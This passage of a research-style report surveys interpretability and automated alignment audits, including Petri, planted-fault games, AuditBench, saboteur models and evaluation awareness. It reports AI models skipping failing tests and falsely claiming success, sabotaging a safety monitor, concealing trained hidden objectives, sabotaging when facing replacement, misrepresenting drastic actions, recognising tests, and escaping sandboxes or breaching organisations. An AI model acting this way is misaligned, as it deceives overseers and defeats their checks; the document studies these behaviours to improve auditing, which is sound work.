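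The comparison with older results is also misleading, because the old and new figures measure different things. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could explain only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the 2023 test, in which a short explanation had to account for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if nobody can say precisely when it will activate.

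Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, there could still be superposition in the model's running list, where many neurons' outputs add up.

### Tests of the neuron claims

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided firmer evidence in November in a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. They kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the weak, hard-to-explain activations seem to matter little.

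They then had AI agents describe neurons in plain language and gave the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations predicted from its description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable, but the test covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata and work at Goodfire, also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

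Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in an Anthropic programme, came to a partly similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the inputs are unrelated. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so a list of such descriptions could miss what the neuron does. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

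The results on scale are less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Anyone explaining a token has to account for all the neurons it needs, so larger models look harder to explain by this measure, even if each of their neurons is cleaner.

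### Naming neurons and explaining computation

Like the list of features in the Dallas example, a list of neuron names leaves out how the parts work together.

Nanda makes a related point about safety. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one for socks. But the number of possible combinations is a real obstacle. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or the attention heads that move information between tokens. Most of these pairs probably never matter, but researchers don't know in advance which ones do.

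A computation such as recalling a fact can be spread across many neurons even when the individual neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, which should make them easier to interpret. But an explanation of how the model recalls the fact still has to include all of them and what each contributes.

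A plausible name may not show that the model learned anything. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 study in which Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights. Automated scores for how well the features could be described were similar to those for trained networks. The study tested SAE features rather than neurons, but anyone naming neurons would also need to compare their results with those from random networks.

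Tigges and colleagues do more than name neurons. They trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then group the neuron's uses by those connections. This gives local explanations of how neurons work together. A complete account would have to combine these explanations and predict the model's behaviour on inputs not used to build them.

### Models built to be readable

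Another option is to train a model that is easier to explain from the start. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to nearly every number in the running list. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to stay at zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

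They then gave the models simple tasks and removed everything a task didn't need. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text. A person can follow every step without a separate dictionary.

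Making a model's weights sparser makes it less capable at a given size. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in Qwen3-32B. They also estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability. Developers in a competitive market are unlikely to accept that for their main products.

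A readable model could still help people study ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues reported preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the sparse model's circuits could explain the dense model. But the sparse model would then be another stand-in, and researchers would again have to show that it matches the dense model.

Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that making a model more readable may not always require such a large trade-off, since changes intended to help its deep layers learn also made its last layer clearer. It is unknown whether similar changes would work for language models.

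### The verdict of Barez and colleagues

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They credit researchers with explaining circuits for tasks such as simple arithmetic and working out which person a sentence refers to, and with extracting features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. The survey also covers practical uses, including editing facts in models, steering their behaviour and monitoring them.

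They are more cautious about the safety benefits. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly, where looking inside a model is most attractive. They list incompleteness, scale and robustness to adversaries as open problems, along with the question of when safety requires a mechanistic explanation at all. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. They regard mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, to be used together with behavioural safety measures.

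## How does an automated audit work, and how often does it find a planted fault?

In an automated audit, an AI agent puts a model in many made-up situations and records what the model does. People then look through the records for faults. This doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, though some auditing agents also have tools that read its activations.

### One audit, step by step

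Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a good example of an automated auditing tool. Anthropic released the tool as open source in October 2025, after using similar agents on its own models.

A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe a situation and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model then acts out the situation. It writes the standing instructions for the target, the model being audited, and sends it messages as a simulated user. It also invents tools for the target, such as a command line or an email account, and makes up their output. It can rewind the conversation to try something else, or write the opening words of the target's reply. Afterwards a judge model scores each transcript, and the researcher reads those with the most worrying scores.

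In this invented example, the engineer with the 2,000-line pull request wants to know whether her coding agent's model hides failed tests. In her seed instruction, she tells the auditor to ask for a faster data loader and to make one test impossible to pass. The auditor poses as a busy colleague and asks the target to speed up the loader and report back once all the tests pass. The target edits a file and runs the tests. Neither the file nor the tests exist, so the auditor makes up a result in which 41 tests pass and one, which checks the order of the records, fails. After trying twice to fix the failure, the target marks that test to be skipped and reports that everything passes. The auditor rewinds to just before the report and, still posing as the colleague, asks whether the target skipped anything. This time the target admits that it did.

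The judge first quotes the key passages, here the skipped test and the false report. It then writes a summary and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions. This one might get an 8 for deceiving the user and a 1 for self-preservation. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details when it had to quote the evidence first.

The engineer would still need to read the transcript herself. She might decide that the colleague's wording practically invited the target to cheat, and rewrite the seed. Early versions of Petri's auditor often asked leading questions, and some pressed the target until it misbehaved.

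Petri's main advantage is speed. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. But people still have to supply the ideas, because Anthropic found that models were good at varying a seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. An audit therefore mostly covers situations that someone thought of.

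The auditor also imitates users imperfectly. In a sample of its simulated user messages, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often as in real people's chats, and each message contained 5.8 times as many questions. A target model that detects these signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use.

The judge's scores are also fairly noisy. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between the two scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare models and to choose transcripts to read, but considers their absolute values rarely useful.

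### Why researchers plant faults

If the engineer's audit had found nothing, she couldn't have known whether the model was honest or the audit had missed something. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. They repeat this with many faults to estimate how often an audit succeeds.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a test with human auditors, run as a game between teams. The planted fault involved reward models, which imitate human raters by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The organisers used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned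 a general aim of pleasing reward models. The organisers also trained it never to admit to such an aim.

Four teams then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. After the teams had done some open-ended investigation, the organisers showed them one of the odd behaviours. Each team had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams got the right answer. They had found the small part of the training data that described the biases, so they could read the list there or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

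The best-performing team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the SAE features that were active until one for reward-model bias turned up. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search for training documents with a similar meaning to that sentence worked equally well, so the audit may not have needed interpretability.

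SAEs did better when the search started from the odd behaviour itself. A document search based on the chocolate omelette returned only more recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias, and the researchers confirmed that these caused the chocolate to appear by switching them on and off. So SAEs can find a cause that a text search misses, though Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams. There may also be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

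### Auditing agents and saboteurs

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent can start again from the same point as many times as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on three auditing agents with different tasks:

| The agent's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden objective in the game above | Solved in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
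| Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Search for any concerning behaviour through many conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The 88% figure comes from tests in which a researcher told the agent what to test for, so it doesn't measure how often the agent detects unknown faults. The agent that found seven of ten behaviours did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review. In the hidden-objective game, single runs often failed because the agent stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's results on it may not carry over to other models.

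Sabotage is a fault that matters more for AI-written code. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's own work. To make the training data, they instructed the model to sabotage tasks, removed the instructions and the model's private planning from the transcripts, and trained on what was left. Two other versions were benign. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning that they weren't trained to evade audits or make their sabotage hard to detect.

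An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models. He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, although those also showed some red flags.

In one transcript, the auditor asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur changed the monitor's functions so that they searched for nothing, which kept memory use low. It then reported, truthfully but incompletely, that it had fixed the crash.

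The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The benign models were unusually erratic, so a few incriminating cases hardly moved the averages. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading high-scoring transcripts himself. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three on its own if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models.

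Encouragingly, the audit found examples of egregious sabotage even though the saboteurs rarely committed it on ordinary customers' coding tasks (less than 1% of the time for two of them). But Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks, and the researchers have not seen their agents do this effectively.

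### AuditBench

The tests so far involved only a handful of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to compare auditing tools more systematically. The behaviours include flattery, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and passing impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code and presenting this as a complete solution. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme.

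The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. In an earlier account of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models at first confessed on about half of test prompts. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods produced 56 models.

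The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten possible hidden behaviours. A run counted as a success if a grading model matched any of the ten to the target's actual hidden behaviour. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

The agent could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in most it also had one extra tool. Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with certain words. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results at once. White-box tools also use the target's activations, and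 they included SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of the same techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
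| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded black-box tools performed best. White-box tools helped only on the easiest targets, which were the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, and lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

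The 58% success rate for text completion depends heavily on how the researchers planted the faults. The tool succeeded in 87% or 83% of runs on document-trained models, depending on the concealment training, which makes sense because continuing plain text resembles how these models learned the behaviour. From these figures, its success rate on conversation-trained models works out to about 31%. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

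Petri scored low partly because its standard seeds focus on high-stakes sabotage, and few of the 14 planted behaviours relate to that.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test barely helped the agent, or made it less successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

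The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolded versions help because they take these decisions away from the agent.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its limited effort on these false confessions. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of the runs it used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. This helped it find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone.

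An agent can find relevant evidence and still miss a fault if it doesn't form the right hypothesis. On a model that wrote test answers into its code, the SAE tool showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew about the fault would see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

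White-box tools could help a lot when the evidence pointed to a good question. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about regulation and AI governance led it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14, but with scaffolded prefilling, a black-box method, it succeeded in 15.

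As the researchers suggest, the gap may be smaller for more capable agents. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they ran these tests, and stronger models might use the same evidence better.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

These success rates apply to real audits only if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones. Planted faults are probably easier to find, because they can leave traces that natural faults might not. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a clear trace in its activations, and the model's outputs can also reveal its training material. When the agent had one AuditBench model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from Anthropic employees, which revealed what triggered its planted favouritism. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models, given the opening "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan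 to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

Other differences make planted faults harder to find than natural ones. Researchers choose arbitrary behaviours that an auditor has little reason to guess, and train the models to hide them. A natural fault may show up in many situations, and the model may have had no training to hide it.

The method used to plant a fault can make it easier or harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested this in *How to train your model organism*, working at Northeastern University, independently of the large developers. They used several training methods to plant three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, in a small Llama model that answered medical questions. An auditing agent then investigated 163 of the resulting models three times each. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped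 the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it less successful at finding the age bias.

Wang and colleagues also found that training a fault into a model often damages its other abilities, and that this damage is related to the fault's visibility. Among models with a gender bias, those that remained better at ordinary conversation showed fewer signs of the bias in a J-lens readout, but among models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge showed more signs of it. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a tool's score on planted faults depends partly on side effects of the training.

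Some side effects come from mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in one of their training sets ended with a user's message instead of the model's, which taught the affected models to make up replies from users. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

Prompting can miss a fault, natural or planted, that appears only in rare circumstances. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks on these models and on five sound ones, and the bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both groups.

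They then trained each model further on open examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the adjustable weights to change. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour needs less change to show it everywhere. Their measure compares the result with that of unrestricted training:

R = (behaviour score after training a share *p* of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

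With *p* at 5%, all five faulty models learned the behaviour faster than their sound counterparts. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model they came from.

It also worked on natural faults. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't have run. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this with their test prompts, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered it. With *p* at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model. So at least some natural faults are as hard to find by ordinary prompting as planted ones.

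An auditor using this method doesn't have to guess the trigger, but still has to guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model behind the engineer's coding agent has a serious fault. An audit finds such faults 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and this time it finds nothing. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 100 would have a fault. The audit would catch 40 of them and miss 60, and it would also pass the 900 sound models. A fault therefore remains in 60 of the 960 models that passed, or about 6%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a detection rate *d*:

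P(fault | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Applying some of AuditBench's success rates to the same 10% prior gives these results:

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Average of all tools, hardest group of models | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | Chat only, all models | 6.7% |
| 58% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 87% | Best tool, easiest group of models | 1.5% |

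The 10% is an assumption, and the AuditBench rates are a rough guide to *d*. The agent named ten candidates every time, and a real auditor would have to work out which, if any, was a real fault. On the other hand, a developer can use a stronger agent, run it for longer and have people read the transcripts. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, a person with an agent found all three saboteurs. If the true detection rate had been 40%, that would have happened only about 6% of the time, so the rate for overt sabotage is probably higher.

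There is very little evidence about false alarms. AuditBench has no sound models in its main results, and the saboteur test had only two. A method that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both a quarter of the time. False alarms make a positive result much less reliable but barely affect a clean one. If the audit in the example flagged 10% of sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean audit would rise from 6.3% to 6.9%, but only 31% of flagged models would have a fault.

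Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because some faults are easy for a given agent to find and others are nearly invisible to it. If five runs each had an independent 40% chance of finding a fault, they would all miss it only 8% of the time, and five clean results would reduce the chance of a fault to under 1%. In the extreme case, where an agent always finds the same 40% of faults and never finds the rest, five clean runs provide no more evidence than one.

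AuditBench's results lie between these extremes. With chat alone, the agent found the excessive concern for animals in 94% of runs and the previously described model's scepticism about regulation in 6%. If runs are independent, five would almost certainly find the first fault at least once but would find the second only 28% of the time, an average of 64%. Applying the average single-run rate of 50% to both faults would overstate this as 97%.

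The July 2025 agents show a similar pattern. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling many runs raised the solve rate to only 42%, though pooling also required picking out the right finding from the wrong ones.

Switching to a different kind of tool can help more than repeating a run with the same tool. On the model that was sceptical of regulation, one run with activation oracles was much more likely to find the fault than five runs with chat alone. An auditor of a real model doesn't know in advance which tool will lead her to the right hypothesis, so she would have to try several and spend more time ruling out false leads.

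## What have audits of frontier models found, and what have they missed?

When a developer audits a model it plans to release, nobody knows how many faults the model has, so nobody can calculate what share the audit found. The results can still show how models compare and which kinds of misbehaviour are common. People learn what an audit missed only if the model later does something the auditors should have predicted.

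### Comparing models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An auditing agent similar to Petri's held long conversations with four OpenAI models and two Claude models, and a Claude model scored the results.

None of the six models was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, often behaved as well as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. In one conversation, a simulated wealth manager wanted to earn higher fees from a 68-year-old widow who had worried about volatility. GPT-4.1 proposed putting 55% of her money into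 equities, including triple-leveraged funds, and calculated the extra fees.

The ranking depended partly on the auditor. Bowman and colleagues ran a second agent 50 times on each model without giving it any scenarios, and in those runs o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had also designed the tool-use set-up around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. In the scenarios about strategic deception and self-preservation, the auditor often failed to create the intended situation, and the judge often lost track of the consequences of the target's actions. Bowman and colleagues saw little that worried them in these scenarios but published no scores. The exercise therefore gives fairly good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about deception.

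Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared newer models on 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, each ran every seed once per target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then scored all 362 transcripts for each target, which reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking drastic steps that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

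Two runs per seed are also too few to catch rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs of a scenario, an auditor who runs it twice has only about a 2% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. The auditor would need about 230 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Overeager agents

Google DeepMind built an auditing tool on top of Petri to look for sabotage by coding and research agents. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour.

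Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model played its role too enthusiastically or pursued its goal too hard. They also built an investigator agent that changes details of a scenario and reruns it. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model, and it committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. After the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. Sabotage generally fell close to zero when scenarios were more realistic and had fewer nudges.

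This is fairly reassuring about the model's aims, since a model set on sabotage shouldn't depend so heavily on one sentence. It is less reassuring for the engineer with the 2,000-line pull request, because people write careless or alarming sentences in real work too. An overeager agent might weaken a test of her data loader because that is the quickest way to finish.

DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* uses the company's own research code instead of a simulation. A honeypot is an opportunity that would tempt a misaligned model but not an aligned one. In one test, the model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to a monitor that checks models for scheming. A misaligned model could invent an excuse to reverse the upgrade. These tests are more realistic than Gram's but cover fewer situations. From both projects, the researchers conclude that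 current Gemini models don't seem to be coherently misaligned, although prompts can lead them into sophisticated scheming.

### Looking inside models before release

A transcript doesn't show whether a model recognised a test without saying so, or whether it represented an action as forbidden while taking it. Anthropic has used interpretability to look for such cases in its pre-release assessments since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and publishes the results in system cards, the long reports that accompany its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has sections on unspoken awareness of tests and on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 had treated a situation as a test without saying so.

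Anthropic went further in its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, which summarizes the card's alignment assessment, reports that representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The model also occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work, including how to hide what it had done, without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

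*White-Box Interpretability*, another summary in the same series, reports that steering the model with directions for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering with directions for negative emotions reduced them. It also describes a tool that puts activations into words but may invent details. Anthropic treats it as solid evidence when the tool mentions the same concept at many points in a text. Repetition makes a one-off error less likely, but the tool could still make the same mistake each time.

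Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The internal evidence indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Clearer instructions may help if a model deletes files because it has misunderstood its permissions, but they are less likely to help if it has already registered that it shouldn't delete them.

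The effect of these audits on Anthropic's decisions is harder to see. For Mythos Preview, the company introduced 24 hours of alignment testing, involving interpretability researchers, before staff could use the model in agentic tools. But a worrying internal result doesn't necessarily stop a release. When researchers suppressed the representation of being tested in the next model, Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

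Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and outside testers often ask different questions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. METR examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research but did not try to assess alignment. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

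The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for sabotage. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes how AISI cuts off a synthetic record of sabotage partway through and asks the model being tested to continue. AISI was also one of the outside testers of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's card, Mowshowitz calls the card "stingy" next to Anthropic's.

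### When a model recognises the test

An audit is useful only if the target would behave in much the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness threatens this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose the target recognises a share *a* of the test runs. The misbehaviour rate that auditors observe is then

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

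If a model recognises 43% of its runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, a 1% rate of misbehaviour across all runs would modestly understate its rate in the rest, which is 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.75%. But models may recognise the most tempting scenarios most often, and the remaining runs would then provide little evidence of how they behave under strong temptation.

The 43% comes from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that internal readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos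 5.2.

Other measures of test awareness give different figures. A judge can count how often a model says in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this misses awareness the model doesn't express. The 8–17% that a probe found for Mythos Preview isn't comparable with the newer scores. AISI has also given a model two transcripts and asked which one is the test. This probably overstates awareness in ordinary use, because the question tells the model that one of them is a test.

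Cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the score shows that awareness affected a choice but not whether it made the choice safer. In Gram, awareness usually made Gemini safer, but the model sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that it was supposed to pass a test of deception. Anthropic tested the effect of awareness more directly by suppressing these representations, although suppression may also disturb other parts of the computation.

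Developers have had some success making tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the target sees them. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5%. The figures cover only awareness that the model expresses. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much.

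Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative when the tests were more realistic. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now appeared later and among ordinary material. This may also explain part of Gram's near-zero rates in more realistic scenarios. A lower score can mean either that the earlier test caused the misbehaviour or that the new test no longer presents the temptation.

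Some features of a test can't be removed without changing what it measures. A scenario about misuse of power has to give the target power, even if that looks unusual. Several groups therefore start from recorded work, which is more realistic than anything an auditor invents. One method, LURE, replays real agent sessions and adds a single request that tests alignment. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 included selected sessions from its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* proposes starting from public coding sessions with no known misbehaviour, which outsiders could also use. The engineer could use a similar method to start an audit from a recorded session on her own training system, where the files and tests would at first be real.

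Despite these efforts, models seem to be increasingly aware that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 expressed this awareness significantly more often than earlier models had. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

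### The intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were found to have broken into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Anthropic then disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had also breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

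Anthropic had published assessments of several models in the months before this, and it revised its view afterwards:

| Anthropic's document | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Risk report on Mythos Preview, April | Apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles, and is better able to |
| System card for Mythos 5, June | Close to the best earlier models in alignment, but sometimes reckless or destructive in pursuing a user's goals |
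| System card for Opus 5, 24 July | Recalls that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, as very low |
| System card for Mythos 5.1, September | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment now low instead of very low |

The audits had not missed the tendency altogether, since Anthropic had already warned in April about this general kind of behaviour. The card for Mythos Preview described an early version escaping from a restricted environment and publicising its exploit on public websites, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts.

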